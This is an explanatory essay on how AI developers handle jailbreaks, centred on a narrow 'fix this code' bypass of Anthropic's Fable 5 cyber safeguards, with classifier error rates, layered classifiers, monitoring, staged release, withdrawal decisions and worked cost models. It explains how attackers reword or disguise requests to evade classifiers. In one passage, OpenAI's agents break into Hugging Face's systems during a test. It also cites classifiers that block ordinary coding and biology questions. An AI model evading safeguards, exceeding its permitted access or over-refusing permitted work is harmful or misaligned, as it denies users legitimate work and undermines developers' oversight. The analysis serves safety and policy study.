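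In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK attributes a false-positive rate of roughly 5% to Anthropic and says that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. It is unclear from the quotation whether the 5% refers to requests or to whole sessions. The difference matters because one false alarm in a session of 50 requests makes the whole session count as a false positive, but only 2% of its requests.

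The wide margin stopped familiar attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about hacking. But a margin helps only against requests that still look somewhat suspicious. A plain request to fix code may score close to 0, and a threshold of 0 would block half of all harmless requests.

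### The fix for Fable 5

Anthropic says the classifier it trained after the Amazon report blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. In its list of cyber uses, Anthropic classes debugging and the repair of "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign, so it would count most of these extra blocks as mistakes.

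Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon tests. Someone who repeated those tests after the fix might get the same results from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards prevented it. The new classifier is useful mainly if the same request could have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that are harder to find, which nobody has publicly tested. Programmers whose requests it blocks by mistake get the weaker model either way.

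### What "over 99%" leaves open

If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a fix blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be about 10% after ten attempts and 95% after 300, so the fix would delay a patient attacker by an afternoon.

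But the attempts may not be independent. Suppose the classifier misses every program written in one rare programming language and catches everything else, and such programs make up 1% of the test. An attacker who resends a blocked program 100 times will be blocked every time, while one who sends a program in the rare language will succeed on the first try. A tester would still report 99% blocked. Attackers can also improve their chances by learning from each block, or lose their account before the hundredth attempt. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it used or whether they were different programs, different wordings or repeated runs.

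Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that "isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker". If so, the 63% is the chance of getting an answer that wouldn't be useful to an attacker. Anthropic doesn't explain how it judged this. If it used only the easy flaws from the Amazon report, the result is weak evidence of how much an answer that gets through would reveal about a difficult flaw.

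The figure also doesn't cover reworded requests that might lead the model to the same flaw. The classifier may well catch some of these, since Anthropic aimed it at the behaviour and not just the three words, but the company has published no block rate for them. If the classifier stopped 99% of requests in the original wording and 80% in another, an attacker who switched to the other wording would get through in five attempts on average. Anthropic could measure the block rate for reworded requests by keeping some wordings out of the classifier's training and testing it on those. It could also run the classifier on a sample of ordinary debugging requests to measure how much legitimate work it blocks.

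### Moussouris's objection

Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon paper, argued on Luta Security's blog in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defence. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and stopping a model from finding and repairing flaws for attackers would also stop it from doing so for defenders.

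Her argument is strongest where attackers and defenders send identical text, like the thief and the programmer with the same login page. In the table's terms, the two bell curves then coincide. However it is trained, a classifier that reads only the request and blocks 99% of the attackers' messages will also block 99% of the defenders'.

A classifier that also reads the answer can allow a repair but block a working exploit, or allow an easy flaw but block one that only Fable 5 could find. This is roughly what Anthropic says it wants. But Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing a security patch, so allowing repairs can still help them. Blocking the hardest flaws also hurts defenders most, because they are least likely to find those flaws without help.

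Anthropic responds to the general problem by arguing that no single safeguard has to be perfect, because several together make jailbreaks difficult and laborious. That is a reasonable answer for jailbreaks that take months to find, but it is less convincing for "fix this code", which took no effort to write. An attacker also has more reason to keep rewording a blocked request than a programmer who wants to finish their work.

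When Fable 5 returned, Moussouris wrote in her July post for Luta Security that the fix had slowed defenders down, as she had predicted. She would remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defensive work. She doesn't measure the slowdown, but Anthropic's admission about routine coding supports her claim that there was one.

### Did the false alarms fall later?

They probably did, although Anthropic supplied all the figures and measured blocks, not the accuracy of the July classifier by itself. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests one reason the company was in a hurry. Joseph Perla, who founded a firm that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted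 to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

Part of the September reduction came from Anthropic letting users search source code for flaws, though Fable 5.1 still wouldn't develop exploits, test networks by attacking them or scan compiled programs. Anthropic's announcement describes the 60% as a fall in interventions in one place and a fall in false positives in another. These are different quantities, because permitting a previously forbidden task reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

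Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early tests showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the two measurements are comparable, cyber blocks have fallen by about 84% since Fable 5. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, but a count of blocks can't show that. Outsiders will struggle to check this claim because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, as The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out.

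The September change partly vindicates Moussouris. Anthropic removed much of the burden on defenders when it stopped trying to block the search for flaws. Its experience in biology suggests better classifiers can also help. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model.

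Better training moves the bell curves for harmless and harmful requests further apart. If harmful requests in the earlier example centred on 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 2.0 would miss 23 of them, the same number the old classifier missed at 1.0. It would block 2,275 harmless requests instead of 15,866, a reduction of 86%. Whether the biology classifier improved in this way is unclear, because Anthropic says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous content and gives no rate of missed attacks. Training also works only if harmful and harmless requests differ in some way the classifier can learn. A patient asking about a blood test writes differently from a virologist, but a harmful and a harmless request to fix the same file may not differ at all.

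### What layered classifiers cost

Anthropic has published better measurements for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for hacking. These measurements are of constitutional classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

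In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems, starting with their own version of the earlier design. They paid people to attack each system and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
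|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores. Because suspicious exchanges get a second check instead of an immediate refusal, the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

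As with automated judges, a second classifier helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers did with each other. With the refusal rate held at 0.1% on a standard set of conversations, combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the last system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak. Even if that system were no stronger than the earlier design, there would be about a 12% chance that testers would find at most one. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic.

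The 0.05% refusal rate is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so chemists would probably see a higher rate. Avoiding refusals of legitimate work is harder for a cyber classifier, because many people use Claude for programming and much ordinary programming resembles the early steps of an attack.

Classifiers can also increase the jailbreak tax by forcing attackers to disguise what they want. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of hiding requests and answers from the older classifiers. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

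### When a classifier fails

Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. One request to repair a login page reveals little about the user's intent, but an account that submits code from 50 unrelated companies might stand out. A security consultant's account would stand out too, so someone has to investigate before acting. Monitoring works best against attacks that take many steps, because the developer can interrupt them, but it can't retract an exploit that the model has already written.

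This kind of monitoring needs records, which many businesses don't want an AI company to keep. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system stores the data on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This works better against a rogue employee than against a company that is itself the attacker. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and, in the meantime, to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention. This leaves less evidence for connecting separate conversations.

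Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose a developer bans an account after 20 blocked requests and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker would succeed with 18% of accounts and need between five and six accounts on average. That would deter an amateur but not an organisation with thousands of accounts. Techzine repeats the allegation that Alibaba gathered tens of thousands of illicit accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Bans would also affect legitimate users when the classifier makes mistakes. A programmer whose harmless requests are wrongly blocked 1% of the time would be banned after about 2,000 requests.

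Verified access deals more directly with Moussouris's objection, because the developer learns who is asking, which it can't learn from the text of a request. Organisations can apply to use Mythos for security work through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, though Moussouris expected that most would never qualify. Pogorelec reports that by November Anthropic had expanded the programme and also let enterprise customers outside it use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks their repair. This lets more defenders use the model for a limited task, but a volunteer who maintains free software without an enterprise contract would still have to get verified or use Fable. Verification also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who takes over an approved account no longer has to get past the stricter classifiers.

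## Should one narrow jailbreak stop or reverse a release?

One narrow jailbreak should stop or reverse a release if it gives attackers something seriously harmful that they couldn't get elsewhere and no smaller measure would contain the danger. Few narrow jailbreaks meet both conditions. The parties to the Fable 5 dispute applied other rules, though, and developers' and governments' published policies mostly leave the decision open.

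### Four rules for the decision

US officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take Fable 5 down, according to Herrera and Nolan. This demand reflects a general rule that a developer must fix any credible way past a dangerous model's safeguards or withdraw the model. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, a jailbreak that has produced only trivial output so far might later produce something serious. The developer is in the best position to find out how much the jailbreak can unlock, but it loses money if the problem turns out to be serious. Officials applied the rule only to models above the bar that Mythos had set, so it didn't affect most of the market.

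Anthropic wanted only broad or severe jailbreaks to stop or reverse a release. In its 12 June statement, it objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one potential narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying that standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in use has non-universal jailbreaks. AISI's testing supports the point about safeguards, since by December 2025 its testers had broken every system they had tried.

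Whether releases would halt depends on how strictly officials apply the rule. If a model may go on sale only when nobody can find any bypass, Anthropic is right that they would. If the developer only has to take the model down while it repairs each bypass, the model would still be available part of the time. For example, if testers found a new jailbreak 30 days after each return and every repair took 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, the model would be offline 39% of the time. That wouldn't halt releases, but few businesses would build anything on such a model.

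Moussouris and the other security professionals who opposed the export controls relied mainly on a comparison with other models. They judged a jailbreak by the risk it adds to what attackers can already do. They argued that withdrawing a model that gives attackers nothing new doesn't slow them down, and takes a tool away from defenders. Anthropic made this argument too, alongside its point about narrowness.

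A stricter rule would keep a dangerous model off general sale unless outsiders could verify its safeguards. No organisation appears to have proposed exactly this rule, but the Dukakis Institute, a policy group, comes close in its comments on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute objects that OpenAI chose the threshold, designed the scale and did the assessment. It wants a registry of models that have crossed such thresholds, with the evidence and the safeguards each one needs.

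OpenAI's leaders have since moved closer to this view. On 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce this.

### How the rules handle two cases

Two earlier cases show where the rules differ. One is "fix this code", assuming Anthropic is right that the request gave attackers nothing new. The other is the invented hospital prompt, which took a specialist four months to find and reveals one unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use. Only she and the developer know about it.

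| Rule | "Fix this code", no capability gain | Secret prompt that reveals the hospital flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fix any bypass or withdraw | Fix it or take the model down | Fix it or take the model down |
| Count only broad or severe jailbreaks | Leave the model up | Act, because the result is severe |
| Count only added risk | Leave the model up | Act until hospitals have repaired the software |
| Require verified safeguards | Depends on tests before the release | Depends on tests before the release |

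The fix-or-withdraw rule treats a harmless finding and a catastrophic one alike. In the hospital case, the developer could comply by blocking one prompt, but the flaw would still be in the hospitals' computers, where another attacker could find it without any model. The urgent step is to tell the company that makes the software.

Counting only broad or severe jailbreaks works if a narrow jailbreak can count because it is severe. In its June statement, Anthropic objected to a recall in a sentence that mentions only narrowness. Read alone, that sentence would also rule out a recall over the hospital prompt. But Anthropic also argued that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them, which isn't true of the hospital flaw. The draft severity scale from July is clearer, because assessors can raise a rating because of a single dangerous output.

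Even a top severity rating doesn't settle whether to withdraw the model. As long as the hospital prompt stays secret and works on nothing else, switching the model off for everyone achieves little more than blocking the prompt. Withdrawal becomes reasonable if the prompt leaks before the developer can block it, or if similar prompts seem to work on other software.

The added-risk rule gives sensible answers in both cases, but only if somebody has measured the added risk properly. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models on the easy flaws from the Amazon report. An official who suspected that the same request would also work on hard flaws could accept the rule and still want the model offline. Much of the June dispute may therefore have come from the lack of a comparison on hard flaws.

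Under the verification rule, the decision depends more on what counts as verification than on the jailbreak itself. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If that is enough verification, the model passes in both cases, even though the testers would probably have missed a prompt that took four months to find. If verification means showing that no jailbreak exists, no current model could pass. A workable rule needs a standard between these two, such as how long a skilled team must search before finding a jailbreak.

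### What the developers' own policies require

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a published rule that one narrow jailbreak must stop a release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them for, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns people who misuse a model for hacking, so the policy didn't cover how Anthropic should respond to the Amazon finding. Version 3.4 came out a week after Fable 5 returned, and none of the five changes Anthropic lists in it is about jailbreaks.

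For weapons, the policy does cover safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain red-teaming, bug bounties, access controls, and classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. It also recommends an industry-wide standard, under which a developer should make a strong case that its restrictions are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that works once in fifty tries, or that the developer blocks within a day, is not a reliable, sustainable way around the restrictions, so a model could meet this standard despite having narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's earlier plan for the same safeguards, from 2025, likewise treated "highly effective universal jailbreaks" as the most concerning kind.

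Anthropic's policy has no rule for withdrawing a model when someone finds a jailbreak after launch. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that includes noteworthy changes in its safeguards. It commits to delaying development or release only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and then only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

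Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were firmer. Under version 2, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite, predicts that some people will be upset about the move away from "hard commitments".

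Anthropic may also use the added-risk argument in its Risk Reports. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly because other models are also risky, it must say how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. No similar requirements apply when Anthropic dismisses a single jailbreak because weaker models can do the same.

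OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking as a possible source of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place even during development.

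Under this framework, one narrow jailbreak matters only if it shows that the safeguards no longer reduce the risk enough. The threshold for severe harm is so high that an attack through the hospital flaw could kill hundreds of people without reaching it.

The framework also leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the framework came out, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. The critique expresses fairly little concern about misuse of hosted models, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then take the model down. This is a good argument for most jailbreaks, but it fails for the hospital prompt because the first misuse could itself be disastrous.

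OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Many of these changes respond to a test in July during which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes make it easier to stop a release, but they don't specify what kind of jailbreak would be enough to stop one.

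### What governments require

The European Union comes closest to a general rule. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide before a release whether the model's large-scale risks are acceptable, and their safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks. If the risks stop being acceptable, the company must respond, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

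A narrow jailbreak that seriously undermines a company's reasons for releasing a model could therefore force the company to reconsider them. The hospital prompt probably would, but "fix this code" on easy flaws probably wouldn't. The Code also sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these mainly cover harm that has happened, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. They wouldn't normally apply to a jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates in a test.

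OpenAI explains how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls. Among other things, it set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies share information about software flaws. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The partners can test these models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, is one of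 the bodies Anthropic works with.

Anthropic describes these as its own commitments and calls the industry standard it hopes to build "voluntary", but it also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Even in its protest of 12 June, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Officials instead used export controls to reverse the release of Fable 5, and Commerce has never published a test for how serious a jailbreak must be before it uses those controls again.

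### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could write one for the safeguards of an AI assistant. Red-teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer measures how much effort they need to get harmful help. The developer then puts this figure into a model of how many people would attempt a harmful act, how much effort they would spend, and how often they would succeed only with the assistant's help. The result is an estimate of the harm the assistant adds, which the developer compares with a limit set in advance.

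Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to use a model for an attack. Half of them would spend ten hours trying to get past the safeguards, but only 1% would spend 200 hours. The developer hires 30 red-teamers, and each needs about 200 hours to succeed. If attackers need as long as the red-teamers, ten people a year will get the help they want. If one in 50 of those goes on to carry out an attack that they couldn't have managed otherwise, and each attack does $100 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. A developer whose limit for expected damage is $50 million a year could release the model.

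Some attackers might happen to find a narrow jailbreak that testing missed. None of the 30 red-teamers found one within ten hours, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to 9.5% of similar people might. Among the 500 attackers who would try for ten hours, that could mean about 48 more successes a year. The expected damage would then rise to about $115 million, more than twice the limit, and most of it would come from a jailbreak that nobody had found before release.

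The figure falls again if the jailbreak is narrow. A shortcut that unlocks only one of the ten things attackers want adds about five successes instead of 48, which lowers the total to about $30 million. A quick response helps even more, because a shortcut that the developer finds and blocks after two weeks adds only about two successes, even if it unlocks everything. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after the release and to update the estimate as new jailbreaks appear.

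The calculation assumes that each attack does about the same damage. A shortcut that unlocks one thing in ten is reassuring only if that thing isn't far worse than the other nine. Attackers may also be more skilled than the red-teamers, or share what they find. If someone posts the shortcut on a public forum, all 500 people who would try for ten hours could use it, and the expected damage would pass $1 billion a year.

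According to its November post, OpenAI now uses safety cases too, though as part of a broader effort to manage risks that include models acting against their instructions. A published safety case would let outsiders dispute particular numbers. In the invented example, a critic might accept everything except the assumption that real attackers are no better than the 30 red-teamers.

### Delay, staged access, monitoring and withdrawal

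A developer worried about jailbreaks can delay a release, give a few users access first, release the model and watch how people use it, or withdraw it.

Delaying a release disrupts users least, because nobody depends on the model yet. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company says the delays hurt its research. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also put off training new models by six weeks but said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents.

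A delay is most useful when the developer knows what it needs to fix. OpenAI spent part of the time training Astra to refuse more reliably, and the model refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Waiting to find every narrow jailbreak makes less sense, since each further month of testing tends to find fewer of them. OpenAI evidently didn't wait for that. It released Astra at its highest cyber risk level, knowing that the model failed to refuse 8.5% of the test requests, and relied on classifiers and other layers to stop what the model didn't refuse.

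In a staged release, a small group gets access first. According to Techzine, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in stages, apparently because the Fable 5 shutdown had alarmed it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days".

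Releasing a model to a few users for a few days won't reveal many narrow jailbreaks. Suppose one user in 100,000 finds a particular jailbreak each week. Among 5,000 early users, there is about a 5% chance that anyone finds it in the first week. Among 100 million users, about 1,000 people will. Finding no jailbreaks in the first stage is therefore weak evidence that users won't find any in the second, especially if the early users are trustworthy organisations that aren't trying to jailbreak the model.

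OpenAI has kept a longer-lasting restriction on Astra's advanced cyber features, giving them first to a small group of testers, with more defenders to get access later. This protects against people who would misuse the features openly. But the restricted and public versions are configurations of the same model, so the restriction depends partly on the safeguards that jailbreaks are meant to defeat. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

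Monitoring lets a developer release a model with known weaknesses and respond when people exploit them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company considers high-risk, and it retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It also has a team that responds to new findings around the clock. Monitoring can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its system for detecting unauthorised actions by its models during research uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it watches. Monitoring also comes too late for the hospital prompt, where one answer is enough to cause harm.

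Withdrawing the model stops new misuse at once, including through jailbreaks nobody has reported. It also stops all legitimate use, most of which has nothing to do with the jailbreak, and it can't take back anything attackers already have.

There are intermediate steps between monitoring and full withdrawal. In an October 2024 plan that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says it will be able to change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety limits if it can't patch a jailbreak immediately. With Fable 5, Anthropic could also have sent every request involving code to Opus 4.8 for a few days, since its system already did this with blocked requests. Programmers would have had a worse model, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. The public accounts of the calls on 12 June don't mention such an offer from either side.

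### Why open weights need a stricter test

All of these options except delay depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy. The developer can't block prompts to those copies, close their users' accounts or see how people use them.

Attackers don't need a jailbreak when they can use an open model with its safeguards removed. Techzine points out that people already share such models, which run on a private computer without an internet connection. A narrow jailbreak of an open model hardly matters, because a user who can remove the refusals altogether has no reason to look for a wording that gets around them.

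A developer should therefore judge an open-weight release as if every safeguard had failed. Testers should turn the safeguards off, train the model further on dangerous tasks as attackers would, and then measure its performance. The developer also needs to leave room for error, because better tools may later draw out abilities that the testers missed, and nobody can recall the model when that happens.

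Attackers can also exploit an open model for longer. If a developer blocks a serious jailbreak in a hosted model after two weeks, attackers have had 14 days to use it. If an open model with the same ability stays useful to attackers for two years, they have 730 days, about 52 times as long. An ability that would be tolerable for two weeks in a hosted model may therefore be unacceptable in an open one.

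Releasing the weights in stages doesn't fully solve this, because each stage is permanent. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to generate misinformation. It published the full version that November, and Techzine now calls the model a toy. The fears were exaggerated, but OpenAI had to decide whether to release the full version without knowing that.

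A strict test should account for the advantages of open models. A volunteer who maintains free software can use one without applying for verified access, and researchers can repeat each other's jailbreak tests exactly. Releasing an open model also adds less risk once an equally capable one, such as GLM-5.3, is available. Techzine doubts that a severity standard written in the United States would bind Chinese developers, so a strict test may mostly restrain companies that would have been careful anyway.

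### A worked decision

Suppose a developer with a hosted model has just confirmed a jailbreak and needs time to fix it. It can leave the model up, restrict it by sending all coding and security requests to a weaker model, or withdraw it completely. The expected damage per day from leaving it up is

damage per day = a × g × D

where a is the average number of attackers who use the jailbreak each day, g is the chance that one of them carries out a successful attack that they couldn't have managed otherwise, and D is the damage from such an attack. Restricting the model prevents 90% of this damage but costs legitimate users $2 million a day. Withdrawing it prevents all the damage and costs them $20 million a day. All of these numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which gives the total expected cost per day:

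| Case | a | g | D | Leave up | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix this code", no gain | 100 | 0 | $50 million | $0 | $2 million | $20 million |
| "Fix this code", small gain | 100 | 0.1% | $50 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $20 million |
| Hospital prompt, secret | 0.001 | 10% | $10 billion | $1 million | $2.1 million | $20 million |
| Hospital prompt, leaked | 1 | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $102 million | $20 million |

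For "fix this code", the decision depends on how much capability attackers gain. If they gain none, leaving the model up is best, however many people use the request. Restricting the model becomes the better choice once more than about one attacker in 2,250 gains a damaging attack, and withdrawing it becomes the better choice only once more than 3.6% do.

The model and the prompt are the same in both hospital rows, but the best choice is to leave the model up while the prompt is secret and to withdraw it after a leak. Restricting the model is best when the daily chance that an attacker uses the prompt is between about 0.2% and 18%. If hospitals repair the flaw, g falls to zero and the developer can restore the model even if everyone knows the prompt.

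Other inputs matter less. The time needed for a fix doesn't change the ranking of the three options, because it multiplies all their costs equally. If withdrawal cost users $200 million a day instead of $20 million, the answer would change only for the leaked prompt, where restriction would become the cheapest option.

In June, nobody outside the dispute could tell which of the two "fix this code" rows applied, and the parties may not have known either. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the request also worked on hard flaws, and that 2% of attackers would then gain a damaging attack. On average, 0.1% of attackers would gain one (5% of 2%), as in the second row. On these numbers, both sides would have been right, officials in wanting something done even though the jailbreak was probably harmless, and Anthropic in considering a full withdrawal excessive.

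The developer could test whether the request works on hard flaws. If that took three days, restricting the model in the meantime would cost about $7.5 million, compared with $15 million for leaving it up and $60 million for withdrawing it. If the request failed, the developer could lift the restriction. If it worked, the daily cost would be $100 million for leaving the model up, $20 million for withdrawing it and $12 million for keeping the restriction.
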